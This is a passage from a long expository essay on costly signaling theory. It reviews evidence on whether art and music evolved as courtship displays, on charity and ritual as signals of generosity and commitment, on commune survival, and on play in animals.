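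Fisher's process accompanies every good-genes process, because choosing mates by an inherited ornament links preference and ornament whether or not the ornament reveals health. Mead and Arnold therefore reject the textbook habit of treating the two as rival explanations. How much an ornament's role as an indicator of health adds to Fisher's process remains an open question.

Whether display can survive better ways of checking quality depends on how much it serves as an indicator of quality and how much it is an arbitrary ornament. Suppose peahens could read a perfect test of a male's genes for health. If the train were only an indicator, they would no longer have a reason to look at it. If it were an arbitrary ornament, the test would change nothing, because it would not measure what they like. In a mixed case, the first peahen to rely on the test would have healthy sons whom other females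 ignored, so the preference for the train might persist for a while after the train was no longer useful as evidence of health.

Verification therefore cannot undermine an arbitrary taste, but the taste lasts only while choosers keep it and pass it on. It is also very vulnerable to the kind of competition Hanson and Bostrom describe.

### Miller's proposal about human culture

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed that human art, humor and language evolved largely as courtship displays. His essay *Waste is good* (1999), in Prospect magazine, begins with a pair of headphones that cost £9,652 and sound little better than a £25 pair. He argues that men buy them to impress potential mates, and that wit and creativity are older and better signals of the same kind. Miller relies on Zahavi's handicap principle, but his hypothesis requires only that people in poor condition find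 it harder to perform well.

The strongest form of the argument starts from the fact that people everywhere spend time and effort on art that doesn't help them survive. *The Peacock Fallacy* (Straffon, 2021), a critical review, lists the abilities that art is supposed to reveal, including creativity, concentration and dexterity. Illness or harmful mutations could impair any of them. Very many genes affect the brain, so people would always differ in ways worth detecting, which would answer the lek paradox. Miller adds that in humans both sexes choose mates, so both display. He considers such courtship acts unconscious, so artists need not be thinking about sex.

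The hypothesis has testable consequences. Skill and wit should attract mates even when they bring no money or status. They should be partly heritable and decline when health does. People should display most when they are looking for a partner, and talented performers should have left more descendants, at least in the societies where the traits evolved. Limiting the last prediction to those societies makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Miller concedes that the rich and bright often have fewer children today, and suggests that the instincts for display date from more polygamous times.

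He also concludes that an asexual species that automated its work would have no "domain of waste" to absorb the surplus, whereas a sexual species has an unlimited demand for display. If he is right, art will survive only if courtship does, or if something else rewards the same performances.

Straffon objects that the peacock is the wrong comparison for humans. Human couples usually stay together and raise children, and in many societies relatives arrange marriages and look for hard workers from good families. She concludes that people choose mates mainly for direct benefits, and that art attracts them as a sign of prestige, not of good genes. Art is still a signal on her account, but some of what it conveys, such as access to resources, could be shown with less effort by other means, such as a bank statement.

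### What each mechanism needs

Inheritance can also be cultural. Some songbirds learn their songs by imitating others, and guppies copy one another's choice of mates. Kuijper and colleagues note that imitation favors whatever is already common, which protects an established preference and makes it hard for a new one to spread. *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* describes how a runaway can begin without linked genes if females adjust their choices to the males around them. The requirements below could therefore apply to traditions as well as to genes.

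| Mechanism | Audience | What must vary | What the next generation must inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contests | Rivals | Weapons, strength or threatening displays | The weapon or display |
| Direct benefits | Choosers who gain from a good provider | What males provide, in step with their display | Display and preference, but not necessarily the ability to provide |
| Indicator traits | Choosers who gain healthier offspring | Genetic quality, in step with display | Display, preference and quality |
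| Sensory bias | Choosers whose senses already favor some feature | How strongly males show that feature | The feature and the senses that respond to it |
| Fisher's process | Choosers who can choose for free, or whose choice brings a return because mutation or migration keeps ornaments below the point of balance | Ornament and preference | Ornament and preference, usually together |

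## Tests of whether art and music evolved to attract mates

Researchers have tested three predictions of Miller's hypothesis that art began as courtship. People should find artists more attractive than similar people who make no art, artists should have more sexual partners or more desirable ones, and ancestral artists should have had more children, partly because of genes that also contributed to their art. Evidence for one prediction need not support the others, since an attractive guitarist may stay with one partner for life and a poet with many partners may have no children.

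### Whether art makes people attractive

People say they like creative partners, though they want other things more. *Status and mating success amongst visual artists* (Clegg, Nettle and Miell, 2011) cites a survey of 37 cultures in which men ranked "creative and artistic" seventh among 13 traits in a mate and women ranked it sixth. In *Evolution of Artistic and Athletic Propensities*, being artistic and intelligent came third among married couples, behind both being kind and considerate and being socially exciting.

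Experiments on attraction are less consistent. In *Attractiveness Ratings for Musicians and Non-musicians*, Bongard, Schulz and colleagues (2019) recount one in which women on Facebook received a friend request from a man whose profile picture did or did not include a guitar. The picture with the guitar drew almost three times as many positive responses. But the experimenters used only one man's profile, so the result may not apply to other men or other pictures.

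In *Darwin's sexual selection hypothesis revisited*, Marin and Rathgeber (2022) played 25-second excerpts of Romantic piano music to 35 women and 23 men, all single and heterosexual. After each excerpt, they showed the listeners a face of the opposite sex and said that this person was the pianist. On a seven-point scale, women rated the men's attractiveness at 3.36 on average after silence and 3.54 after music, and their wish to date the men rose from 2.99 to 3.27. Men's wish to date the women rose from 3.22 to 3.41, but they found the women no more attractive.

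These increases are small and may have little to do with musical skill. In an earlier experiment with the same music and faces, women's ratings also rose, although nobody had told them that the person in the picture was playing the music. Pleasant or exciting sounds may make strangers more appealing. In the 2022 experiment, each face appeared four times with music and only once in silence, so familiarity could also have raised the ratings.

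A better test of skill varies how well the supposed musician plays. *How music-induced emotions affect sexual attraction* (Marin and Gingras, 2024) describes an experiment that paired faces with musical improvisations of three levels of quality, all at the same tempo and in a major key to keep the mood similar. Better playing raised most ratings, including those for intelligence and interest in a relationship, but a more attractive face raised them much more.

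Bongard and colleagues found no such advantage for musicians overall when participants neither heard music nor saw a face. The 137 participants read short profiles in the style of a dating website, some of which mentioned that the person sang or played an instrument. If music attracts mates by displaying talent, people who performed in public should have scored highest, but they scored lowest, at 2.89 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.07 for non-musicians and 3.24 for people who made music only in private.

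Wassiliwizky, Wontorra and Ullén (2023) found the clearest conflict between what people say and how they respond, in *How being perceived to be an artist boosts feelings of attraction*. They collected photographs of 190 people, including musicians, painters, camera operators, farmers, physicians and athletes. One version of each photograph showed the person with an instrument, a brush or some other sign of their occupation, and the other showed only the face. Eighty participants rated both versions, about four weeks apart, and only eight noticed that faces recurred.

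When asked directly at the end, participants rated artistic people as more attractive, more likeable and especially more interesting than others. In their earlier ratings of photographs, however, visible signs of an occupation raised attractiveness by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, but musicians gained about 1.2 points less than people in non-artistic jobs. Participants found painters and camera operators no more attractive than non-artists, although they found them more interesting and were keener to meet them.

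The differences are tiny, and the wider photographs may have shown more than an occupation, such as an athlete's build. But the musicians' disadvantage remained after the researchers allowed for age, smiles, typical income and several other factors. The findings may conflict because people thinking about artists in general imagine gifted or famous ones, while the photographs showed ordinary people holding instruments. If so, surveys of stated preferences overestimate how much art helps most people who make it.

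### Effects of fertility and romantic motives

If artistic talent indicates good genes, women might value it most when they are likely to conceive. Marin and Gingras describe two studies by the biologist Benjamin Charlton and colleagues that tested this idea with computer-generated melodies. In the first, women did not like complex melodies more in the fertile phase of their menstrual cycle than at other times. In the second, women heard pairs of melodies, supposedly by different composers, and chose which composer they would prefer as a sexual partner. Those in the fertile phase preferred the composer of the more complex melody for a brief relationship, but not for a long one.

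This pattern fits the good-genes account, since a woman gets little besides genes from a short-term partner. But Marin and Gingras point out that complex music is also more exciting, so the women may have responded to the excitement rather than the composer's talent. In the earlier of the two piano experiments, the women's ratings did not vary significantly with their chance of conceiving.

Other experiments have tested whether thinking about a mate makes people more creative, as it should if they create to attract mates. In 2006 the psychologist Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues reported that it does. According to a summary by Clegg and colleagues, men became more creative after imagining either a brief or a lasting romance, while women did so only after imagining a committed, high-quality partner.

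The method behind these results has since lost much of its credibility. In 2015, David Shanks and colleagues reported that they had failed to reproduce similar effects of romantic thoughts on luxury spending and risk-taking in any of eight experiments, which had more than 1,600 participants in total. They also found strong signs in the earlier literature that researchers had published selectively or adjusted their analyses until an effect appeared. They did not repeat the creativity experiments, so those results may still be correct, but they need independent replication before they can count as strong evidence.

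### Whether artists have more partners

Nettle and Clegg (2005), in *Schizotypy, creativity and mating success in humans*, surveyed 425 British adults, many recruited through an art magazine and poetry organizations. Those who wrote poetry or made visual art seriously or professionally reported more sexual partners than hobbyists and people who made no art. This difference was similar for men and women, and it remained after Nettle and Clegg controlled for impulsiveness, which was also associated with having more partners. The serious artists and poets did not have more children or spend more of their lives in steady relationships.

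Artists may still differ from other people in their social circles, working hours or attitudes to sex, so Clegg and colleagues compared artists with one another. They surveyed 236 visual artists and combined measures such as hours of work, prices, exhibitions and self-rated standing into an index of success. Among the men, an increase of one standard deviation in success was associated with an increase of 0.55 standard deviations in the logarithm of the number of partners. This standardized coefficient (*β*) is large for psychology, but it comes from only 55 men. Among the women, success had no clear association with the number of partners.

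The details fit a courtship display less well. When Clegg and colleagues looked at the parts of their index separately, they found that men had more partners if they spent more hours on art or if art was more important to them. They found no significant link with the parts most closely connected to an audience, which were how many days the men had exhibited their work and how much it sold for.

In *Creative Activity, Personality, Mental Illness, and Short-Term Mating Success* (2012), Beaussart, Kaufman and Kaufman asked 708 students and internet volunteers about their everyday creative activities and their sexual partners over the past year. More creative men had more partners (*β* = 0.24), while for women the link was close to zero. Scientific activities predicted men's numbers of partners almost as well as the performing arts did (0.25 and 0.28), but visual art hardly predicted them (0.04).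 Only 105 participants were men, so the differences between activities are uncertain.

The largest study, *Did sexual selection shape human music?* by Mosing, Verweij and colleagues, found no mating advantage in being musical. It covered 10,975 Swedish twins aged 27 to 54, and measured musical aptitude with tests of pitch, melody and rhythm, and musical achievement by how far each twin had gone in music. Neither aptitude nor achievement was significantly related to how many partners men had had, and women with more musical achievement had had slightly fewer partners.

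| Sample | Measure of art | Men's number of partners | Women's number of partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425 British adults, many of them artists | Seriousness about poetry or visual art | Higher for serious artists | Higher for serious artists |
| 236 visual artists | Artistic success | Higher (*β* = 0.55) | No clear link |
| 708 students and internet volunteers | Creative activities in the past year | Higher (*β* = 0.24) | No clear link (*β* = 0.04) |
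| 10,975 Swedish twins | Musical aptitude and achievement | No clear link | Slightly lower with achievement |

The twin study's results are less likely to be due to chance, and it did not recruit people because they were artists. But it covers only music. Its tests of pitch and rhythm also measure how well people listen, whereas a courtship display depends on how well they perform. Wassiliwizky and colleagues add that most of its measures came from surveys designed for other purposes.

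The number of partners a person has had is also an ambiguous measure of success, because someone who fails to keep partners may have had many. Clegg and colleagues expected successful male artists to prefer brief relationships, but found that their relationships lasted longer. Another study found that musical people were less inclined to casual sex. According to the review *The sexual selection of creativity*, the researchers concluded that both sexes use music to attract long-term partners. That may be correct, but a theory that can explain both having more partners and having fewer needs another test, such as whether artists' partners are more sought after.

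### Whether men and women differ in musical ability

In many species males display and females choose, and the sexes have come to differ in the abilities involved. If men evolved to make music and women to judge it, their musical abilities might differ too. Bertolo, Müllensiefen and colleagues tested 360,009 men and 194,291 women from 208 countries for such differences in *Sex Differences in Human Music Perception are Negligible*. Neither sex had a consistent advantage. The largest difference was 0.11 standard deviations, so a random person from the higher-scoring sex would outscore a random person from the other about 53% of the time.

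Bertolo and colleagues conclude that music probably did not evolve through sexual selection. Their results count strongly against a version of the theory in which men perform and women listen, but not against Miller's view that both sexes choose and display. Marin and Gingras argue that both sexes would need a good ear even if only men performed, since performers have to judge their own playing. Darwin did not claim that men were the more musical sex, and he guessed that women developed musical voices first.

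Clegg and colleagues cite counts of paintings, books and scientific discoveries in which men produced about ten times as much as women. They add that social expectations may explain much of this gap. For most of history women had far less access to training, money and publishers, so these counts are weak evidence about courtship.

### Children and shared genes

Researchers can use twins to test whether genes link musical ability to reproduction. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. In the Swedish data, male twins' musical aptitude correlated at 0.72 in identical pairs and 0.53 in fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference of 0.19 gives the heritability, which means genes account for about 38% of the differences in aptitude among men. Similarly, if a man's musicality predicts his twin's number of children better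 when the twins are identical, some of the same genes probably affect both musicality and number of children.

Mosing and colleagues found partial support for the good-genes account. Musical aptitude was related to intelligence, and among men some of the same genes contributed to both, so musical skill could serve as evidence of a heritable quality. But they found little sign of a reproductive benefit. Musicality had no link to most measures of mating success, and some links were the opposite of what the account predicts. For example, more musical people started having sex later.

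The exception was a correlation of 0.09 between men's musical achievement and their number of children. It accounts for less than 1% of the differences in family size, although selection can act on effects this small over many generations. In the twin model, genes that affect both traits explained nearly all of the correlation, as Miller's hypothesis predicts. But this estimate is so imprecise that the true genetic contribution could easily be zero.

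Modern Sweden is also a poor place to test the third prediction. The twins in the study were born between 1959 and 1985, according to Pacific Standard's *Musicians May Not Have Better Sex Lives After All*, so nearly all of them could use reliable contraception. A musician with ten partners may choose to have the same number of children as an accountant with two. Before contraception, attracting more partners or more fertile ones would often have meant more children, at least for men. Family size now depends heavily on education, careers and choice. Artists' ancestors could therefore have had more children than other people even if artists today don't, and any extra children artists have today could be due to something that didn't exist when music evolved.

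A society with little contraception offers a better test. Sorokowski, Kowal and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the art as adaptation hypothesis through artistic practice and reproductive success*, interviewed 231 men of the Asmat and Kamoro peoples in Indonesian Papua, 101 of whom were woodcarvers. Any man may learn to carve, the skill takes years to master, and carvers have high prestige. The carvers had an average of 4.45 children, compared with 3.64 for the other men.

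Some of that gap of 0.81 children exists because the carvers were about two years older. Adjusting for age reduces it to 0.62. The number of children also levels off after about age 40, and allowing for that reduces the gap to 0.52, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Finally, the researchers adjusted for conscientiousness, manual coordination and creativity (measured by how many uses for a stone a man could think of in 30 seconds). After that adjustment, the carvers had slightly fewer children than comparable men who did not carve.

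This last adjustment doesn't refute the courtship account. If women choose carvers because carving is evidence of diligence and imagination, then comparing equally diligent and imaginative men removes the advantage that carving brings. But diligent men might instead have more children because they provide more food, and take up carving because they have the patience for it, in which case the carving itself wouldn't attract women. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know whether women learn about a man's diligence from his carvings or from living in the same village. The study also didn't measure how good the carvings were, although Miller's hypothesis predicts that the best carvers do best.

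An earlier study of another Papuan group found that more creative men had fewer children and fewer partners, though it did not examine whether the men were artists. Together, the studies from Papua provide at most weak support for the third prediction.

Genetic data from Britain suggest the opposite. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A genome-wide association study of occupational creativity*, searched the genomes of 125,803 people for common variants that occur slightly more often among people in creative jobs. These variants were also associated with having fewer children and a later first birth. The researchers counted science and management as creative work, however, and only 6,625 people, a tenth of those with creative jobs, worked in the arts. Like the Swedish data, these results come from a society with contraception, so they are poor evidence about human origins.

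These findings are more relevant to the future. Whatever selection favored in the Pleistocene, the genes that now incline people toward creative careers seem to be becoming slightly less common in Britain. Hanson expects competition to produce this kind of trend, and whatever admiration creative people receive has not been enough to reverse it.

### Other reasons to make music and art

Courtship doesn't easily explain lullabies, work songs or war drums. Some researchers instead trace music to two kinds of calls found in many species, those that advertise a territory and those that keep companions in touch. People who sing and drum in tight rhythm must have practiced together, so their music gives neighbors good evidence that they are a large and coordinated group. Similarly, a parent who sings to a baby proves that she is nearby and paying attention, since she can hardly sing to the child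 while talking to someone else. On this account, music is an honest signal to allies, rivals and infants rather than to mates.

Others believe that music evolved because it bonds people. Sorokowski and colleagues note that the evidence for bonding is strongest for music and dance. This idea resembles the previous one, but the benefit doesn't depend on convincing anyone of something they can't observe. A choir may grow closer by rehearsing even if no outsider ever hears it. If bonding is the whole explanation, music is not a signal, and it would not become less useful if people had better ways to judge each other's qualities.

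The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that music is a useless by-product of a brain that evolved for other purposes. He gives a similar account of the visual arts, which he traces to abilities that evolved for making useful objects and seeking status. The Papuan results fit this account fairly well, since the carvers' other traits could explain all of their extra children. But a by-product may later acquire a use, much as feathers probably kept animals warm before they were used for flight.

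Art may also convey prestige, as *The Peacock Fallacy* argues. If so, someone other than the artist may benefit from it. Sorokowski, Luty and colleagues (2024), in *The Collector Hypothesis*, described two men of the same age to 180 Asmat and Kamoro people. Both men had many carvings, but one had made his and the other had acquired them. Of the 76 women, 72% would rather marry the collector, and 86% thought he had the higher status. Almost all of the 104 men thought the collector would be more successful with women, but only about half thought he would have more children.

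The men in the story were imaginary, and participants may have assumed that the collector was rich. But a signal of wealth would work by prompting that assumption. The carvings show that their owner had resources to spare, whether or not he could carve or even liked them. This kind of preference rewards owning art and could earn artists a living, but it gives women no reason to prefer the artists as husbands.

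These accounts are compatible. A lullaby may reassure a baby, and a dance may both unite a village and help the best dancer find a spouse. Visual art and music may have different origins, so evidence that women prefer skilled musicians would not explain why people make visual art such as carved shields.

### How far the first premise holds for art

Evidence about courtship only modestly supports the first premise of the signaling reply, that art exists at least partly because it signals. Playing music skillfully can make a person somewhat more attractive, and some groups of artists report more partners, but neither effect appears reliably, and nobody has shown that artistic people had more children because of their art. The best evidence against the courtship hypothesis comes from modern Sweden and Britain, where contraception makes the test weak, so it remains possible.

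Art and music could have evolved as signals even if they did not evolve to attract mates, because signals can also be aimed at rivals, infants or admirers. Including these other audiences makes the signaling premise more likely to be true, and it weakens Bostrom's objection that life without sex would have no use for display. An upload with no mates to impress might still want allies to know that its group is loyal and well coordinated.

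But signaling to audiences other than mates sustains different kinds of art depending on the audience. Groups that want to prove their coordination have a reason to keep making music together, while people who want to prove their wealth only have to own art. If much of art is a by-product or a means of bonding, signaling gives no reason to expect that part to persist.

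## Charity and ritual as signals of generosity and allegiance

A Papuan woman who sees a house full of carvings can infer that its owner has resources, but not that he would share them or stay with her through a bad year. *Content, cost, and context* (Barker, Power and colleagues, 2019) divides what people signal into capital, which includes wealth, strength, skill and connections, and character, which covers values and commitments. An observer could in principle measure capital now, but can confirm character only over time, because it concerns what someone will do later.

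A charitable gift can signal wealth or generosity. Giving away $100 is a much greater sacrifice for a poor donor than for a rich one, so a large gift from a stranger is evidence of wealth. If the audience already knows how rich the donor is, the gift is better evidence of generosity.

The Hadza, foragers in northern Tanzania, seem to respond to both kinds of information. They name good hunters as friends more often than they name other men, but they most often name the best honey collectors as best friends. A hunter has little control over who eats a large animal, because everyone in camp expects a share. A man who finds honey tries to direct it to his relatives and chosen partners, and Barker and colleagues suggest that this shows his commitment to them.

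### A model of public generosity

Suppose 20 people live in a camp and any of them could hold a feast for the others. The host gives up more than he gets from eating at the feast, so nobody holds one without some further reward. *Costly Signaling and Cooperation* (Gintis, Smith and Bowles, 2001) shows how a hidden quality could supply that reward. Some people in the camp are good hunters, and everyone would like a good hunter as an ally or mate but can't tell directly who is one. Each person therefore chooses an ally at random from those who have held feasts.

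Let *s* be what one ally is worth to a host, *p* the share of good hunters in the camp, *c* the cost of a feast to a good hunter, and *c*′ its cost to a poor one. If only good hunters hold feasts, each attracts 1/*p* allies on average, and the signal is honest when

*c* < *s*/*p* < *c*′

Suppose an ally is worth 3, and a good hunter loses 8 by holding a feast while a poor hunter loses 16. If 5 people in a camp of 20 are good hunters, each host gets four allies, worth 12, so good hunters gain overall by holding feasts and poor hunters would lose. If there are 10 good hunters, each host gets only two allies, worth 6, and nobody holds a feast. If there are only two, each gets ten allies, worth 30, and poor hunters start to hold feasts too. With these numbers, the signal works only if the camp has between four and seven good hunters.

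The model excludes repaid favors by having its members meet only once. It therefore shows that generosity could survive without reciprocity, but it doesn't show that this usually happens. It has a second stable outcome, in which nobody signals and people choose allies at random.

Whether the signal is honest doesn't depend on how much the guests benefit. A hunter could prove his skill equally well by spearing fish that are hard to catch and provide little food, or prove his strength by bullying his neighbors. Gintis and colleagues therefore need further assumptions to explain why a signal would help others.

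### Turtle hunters in the Torres Strait

The Meriam, who live on a small Australian island, collect turtles on the beach and hunt them at sea. In the nesting season, whole families wait on a beach until a turtle crawls ashore, then flip it over. All-male hunting crews go out by boat, and one man jumps from the bow onto a swimming turtle. Hunting takes more time, energy and fuel than collecting. When a crew hunts for a feast, it gives away the entire catch, to an average of 175 people.

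*The benefits of costly signaling* (Smith, Bliege Bird and Bird, 2003) compared 50 hunters with 48 other men. It estimated that a hunter would have 4.0 surviving children by age 50 and a non-hunter 1.7, based on the rates at which men of each age had fathered such children. This difference is much larger than the one between Papuan woodcarvers and their neighbors. The hunters also started families earlier, and the mothers of their children were more likely to have a reputation for hard work.

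The researchers tested several other explanations. If hunters had more children because they fed them better, good fishermen should have more children too, since fishing is a more reliable way to support a household. But among the men islanders named as the best fishermen, the seven who also hunted averaged 4.3 surviving children, while the six who only fished averaged 0.7. Family wealth or status doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because 17 hunters averaged 3.1 children while their non-hunting brothers averaged 1.2.

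Gratitude for the meat is also an unlikely explanation. Collectors supply far more turtle to more people than hunters do, yet they gain no renown. When the researchers asked who the best collectors were, islanders replied that anyone who works hard is good at it. After the researchers controlled for hunting, collecting was not linked to how many children a man had.

Brothers can still differ in health and vigor, and a vigorous man might attract partners even if he never hunted. Smith and colleagues acknowledge they could not show that the Meriam judge men by their hunting. The samples of older men were small, and the lifetime figures are projections. Critics argue that luck affects Hadza hunting too much for it to be a good measure of skill, and that Hadza men feed their own families more than the signaling account assumes.

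Even if the signaling account is right, Meriam hunters mainly advertise their strength, skill and leadership, and giving away the meat attracts an audience. A selfish man with the same skills could hunt and share the meat for the same reward, so the study is better evidence that generosity can benefit the giver than that people use it to identify who is generous.

### What an audience adds to giving

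Experimenters can vary who is watching, which field researchers usually cannot. In *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009) had Princeton students earn money for a charity by repeatedly pressing keys. Some worked in private, while others had to share their results with the group afterwards. The researchers also varied whether students earned money for themselves.

Students put more effort into helping the charity when others would learn of it, and personal payment did less to increase their effort in public than in private. Signaling theory predicts this second result, because observers can't tell whether someone who is paid cares about the charity or the money. But students who were already working hard in front of others may have had less room to improve. Ariely and colleagues also note that people may give to show wealth, start a political career, or get into college,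 so we can't tell from the effect of publicity which quality donors want to display.

Later evidence supports the idea that people are generally more generous when they have an audience, though the effect is modest. In *Does observability affect prosociality?* (2018), Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson pooled 134 results from 117 papers and found a correlation of 0.14 between being observed and behaving generously or cooperatively. Observation therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in behavior. Real observers had a larger effect than hints of being watched.

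There are fewer replications of the related claim about rewards. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its record of *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, lists one successful replication, from 2024, of a 2017 study by Chao. That study examined whether incentives can discourage donors, not whether an audience encourages them.

### Why a useless rule can help a church

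A congregation or commune needs members who will contribute when nobody is checking. Anyone can promise to contribute, but people who enjoy the fellowship without doing their share leave less of it for everyone else. In the early 1990s, the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that strict demands keep these free riders out.

Suppose membership is worth 10 a year to a devoted member if everyone contributes, but only 5 if half the members are free riders. It is never worth more than 3 to a free rider. The group then adopts a rule that reduces the value of membership by 4 for everyone, such as a ban on alcohol or an odd style of dress. The free riders leave. The devoted members now get 10 − 4 = 6, more than the 5 they got when half the group were free riders, even though the rule has no direct benefit. Unlike the signal in Spence's model, the rule is an equal burden on both types, and it separates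 them because the devoted get more from belonging.

Iannaccone added that strictness makes those who stay participate more. A member forbidden to drink or dine with outsiders has fewer other ways to spend her evenings, so she spends more of them with the group. This second effect would occur even if everyone already knew how devoted she was.

### Costly rules and the survival of communes

Communes are a natural test, since they collapse if members stop working for one another. Of 143 American communes founded between the Revolution and 1900, 63% of the religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) examined whether costly demands on members could explain such differences, using historical data on the restrictions and rituals imposed by 83 nineteenth-century communes.

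The religious communes imposed more than twice as many costly requirements as the secular ones, and religious communes with more requirements tended to last longer. Among secular communes, the number of requirements had no clear relationship with survival. This difference is hard to explain by cost alone, because a ban on coffee should deter free riders whether or not members believe God commands it.

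Belief may explain the difference. In *Why aren't we all hutterites?* (2003), Sosis develops the anthropologist William Irons's idea that ritual is a hard-to-fake sign of commitment, and asks how people bear its immediate burdens for later benefits. A believer who fasts expects a reward from God that a pretender does not. Sincere belief would then make the signal easier to send, much as love of music makes practice easier for the violinist. Members of a secular commune lack this help unless they value a rule for some other reason.

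The direction of causation is also uncertain. A commune that survives for 50 years has more time to accumulate rules than one that collapses after two, and people who are already devoted may accept rules that would drive others away. Earlier research also used very small samples. One of the few studies to adjust for other differences between communes had only 37 cases.

*Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) recorded which of 454 modern American communes survived from 1995 to 2000.

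| Feature | Survived with it | Survived without it | Clear link after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns all its land | 90% | 82% | Yes |
| Religious path | 86% | 78% | No |
| Fee for joining | 88% | 83% | No |
| Daily shared meals | 87% | 83% | No |
| Rural location | 86% | 81% | No |
| Recognized leader | 86% | 82% | No |
| Required income sharing | 83% | 84% | No |

Larger and older communes also survived more often. Bader and colleagues conclude that religion has no simple, direct effect once the analysis includes such factors. This seriously challenges the older findings but only weakly tests Iannaccone's argument. Missing data left only 233 communes in the adjusted analysis. In that analysis, communes with a joining fee had twice the odds of survival of those without one, and communes that shared income had less than half the odds of those that didn't, but chance could explain either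 result. The researchers had no count of rules about food, dress or sex, and their source left out monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the strictest communities in the country. Religious communes were also about three and a half years older on average. If religion had helped them reach that age, adjusting for age would hide part of its effect.

### Revealing loyalty or creating it

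A commune that takes a new member's savings learns that she is serious, but it also makes leaving much harder for her. Only the first effect is a signal. The anthropologist James Boone made a similar point about feasts, arguing that a true signal informs people about an attribute without changing it. Many demands that groups make both signal commitment and discourage leaving. For example, scars that mark a man as a member of his tribe prove that he accepted pain, but they also identify him to the tribe's enemies, who would not welcome him if he deserted.

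Rituals may also make people fond of one another. In an earlier study of communes, the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki found that the best single predictor of whether a member would leave was how much love they received from the others. If shared meals and prayers work by creating affection, they would be useful even in a group where nobody doubted anyone's loyalty.

Power's fieldwork in Tamil villages in South India provides better evidence that people use ritual to judge one another. Villagers watch one another's worship closely. They are more likely to see someone as strong if that person performs physically demanding acts, such as walking on hot coals, and as generous and of good character if that person worships regularly. They are also more likely to turn to such people for help. This is again a correlation, and regular worshippers may be more helpful for reasons their neighbors can see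 outside the temple.

Some of these displays, such as a mark of ash on the forehead, cost almost nothing, but neighbors could ostracize a villager they caught faking devotion. The meaning of a sacrifice also depends on the audience. In Israel, an ultra-Orthodox man who studies in a religious academy past the age of 40 shows commitment by accepting extreme poverty, and his studies also defer military service. In the United States, which has no draft, members of the same community are more likely to suspect that a man who does this can't hold a job.

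### The good deed that people notice

A deed is a good signal if the right people see it and it would be too difficult or costly for someone without the quality it signals. A deed is helpful if it gives the recipient a lot of what she needs. Among the Meriam, collectors supply more food than hunters, but collecting is so easy that it doesn't distinguish one man from another.

A lawyer who earns $200 an hour might spend 50 hours a year serving meals at a soup kitchen. If she worked those hours instead and donated the pay, the kitchen could hire someone at $20 an hour for 500 hours. She would give up the same amount of time, but the kitchen would get ten times as much help. The donation may still impress her friends less. They see her at the kitchen every week, but they wouldn't learn of a donation she made privately. Even if they knew about it, the time she spends at the kitchen is better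 evidence that she cares than a sum she can easily afford.

Gintis and colleagues give three reasons why helpful signals might still outcompete useless ones. Someone who provides a lot for the group may also have more to offer an ally. People may prefer those who have helped them most, even when the help reveals nothing else about the helper. And food attracts a crowd, so a feast reaches more observers than a useless display of equal cost.

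These explanations work best when the audience receives the help. Guests at a Meriam feast can judge the food the hunters provide because they eat it, but a donor's friends can't easily tell whether an overseas charity has used her money well. Competition for the friends' approval would favor memorable gifts over effective ones, and a rival who cared only about approval could drop the parts of charity that nobody notices.

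### What the evidence supports

The first premise, that these activities exist at least partly because they signal, has better support for charity than for art. In experiments, being observed makes people give more, but the effect is small, and people also give when nobody is watching. Some of that private generosity may be a habit that formed because others usually find out, but signaling gives no direct reason to expect the rest to survive harsher competition.

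The premise is plausible for ritual but harder to separate from rival explanations. People do draw conclusions from one another's devotions, and strict rules could deter free riders, but researchers can't use the commune studies to distinguish these effects from affection or the difficulty of leaving. Whatever the mechanism, demanding rules need not prevent a group from growing. The Hutterites, whom Hanson cites as outgrowing their neighbors, hold property in common and dress plainly.

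## Play in animals and curiosity in learning machines

Some sea lions throw kelp into the air and try to catch it, even when no one is watching. Of the activities in the first premise, play seems to depend least on an audience. If people play because learners have to explore, as Millidge argues, then better ways of checking other people's qualities would not make play redundant. Whether play survived would depend on whether exploring was still an advantage under competition.

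### What counts as play, and what it costs

The ethologist Gordon Burghardt proposed five criteria in 2005, which Llamazares-Martín and Palagi, in *Playing on the Edge of the Sea*, apply to seals and walruses. Behavior is play if

1. it is not fully functional in the form or setting in which it occurs,
2. it is spontaneous and rewarding,
3. it differs from the serious version of the behavior, for example by being exaggerated or by appearing earlier in life,
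4. the animal repeats it, but not in a rigid way, and
5. the animal is not under heavy stress, such as hunger or a threat from a predator.

A sea lion pup that climbs on its mother and bites her face meets all five criteria. The first excludes behavior with an obvious immediate purpose but allows for a benefit later in life.

Play takes energy that a young animal could use to grow. Juvenile Assamese macaques that engaged in more active play grew less, and males, who played more than females, lost more growth. Cheetah cubs often give one another minor injuries in play fights that hamper them for a while.

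The best-known figures on predation come from Harcourt, who recorded 102 attacks by South American sea lions on young fur seals. The sea lions killed 26 pups, about 22 of them (85%) while they were playing in tidal pools. These figures don't measure how much play adds to the danger. If pups spent 85% of their time in the pools playing, play was no riskier than anything else they did there.

### Whether animals play because they have energy to spare

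Burghardt suggested that play is common in young mammals because their mothers' milk gives them a reliable supply of energy. This resembles Hanson's account of leisure in rich societies, and it implies that play would decline if competition pushed incomes back toward subsistence.

Experiments support part of this idea. In *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats*, Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues (2002) gave wild meerkats extra food for 48 weeks. These meerkats played more than twice as much as others that received none. A shorter feeding experiment indicated that the extra energy itself increased play, not just the reduced need to look for food.

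An animal can need spare energy to play and still lose something by playing. Earlier studies found that playful animals grew faster, which suggested that play had almost no downside. *Immature development in wild Assamese macaques (Macaca assamensis)* points out that those studies did not control for food, and well-fed animals may both play more and grow faster. Its own results, which account for the food supply, contradict that idea.

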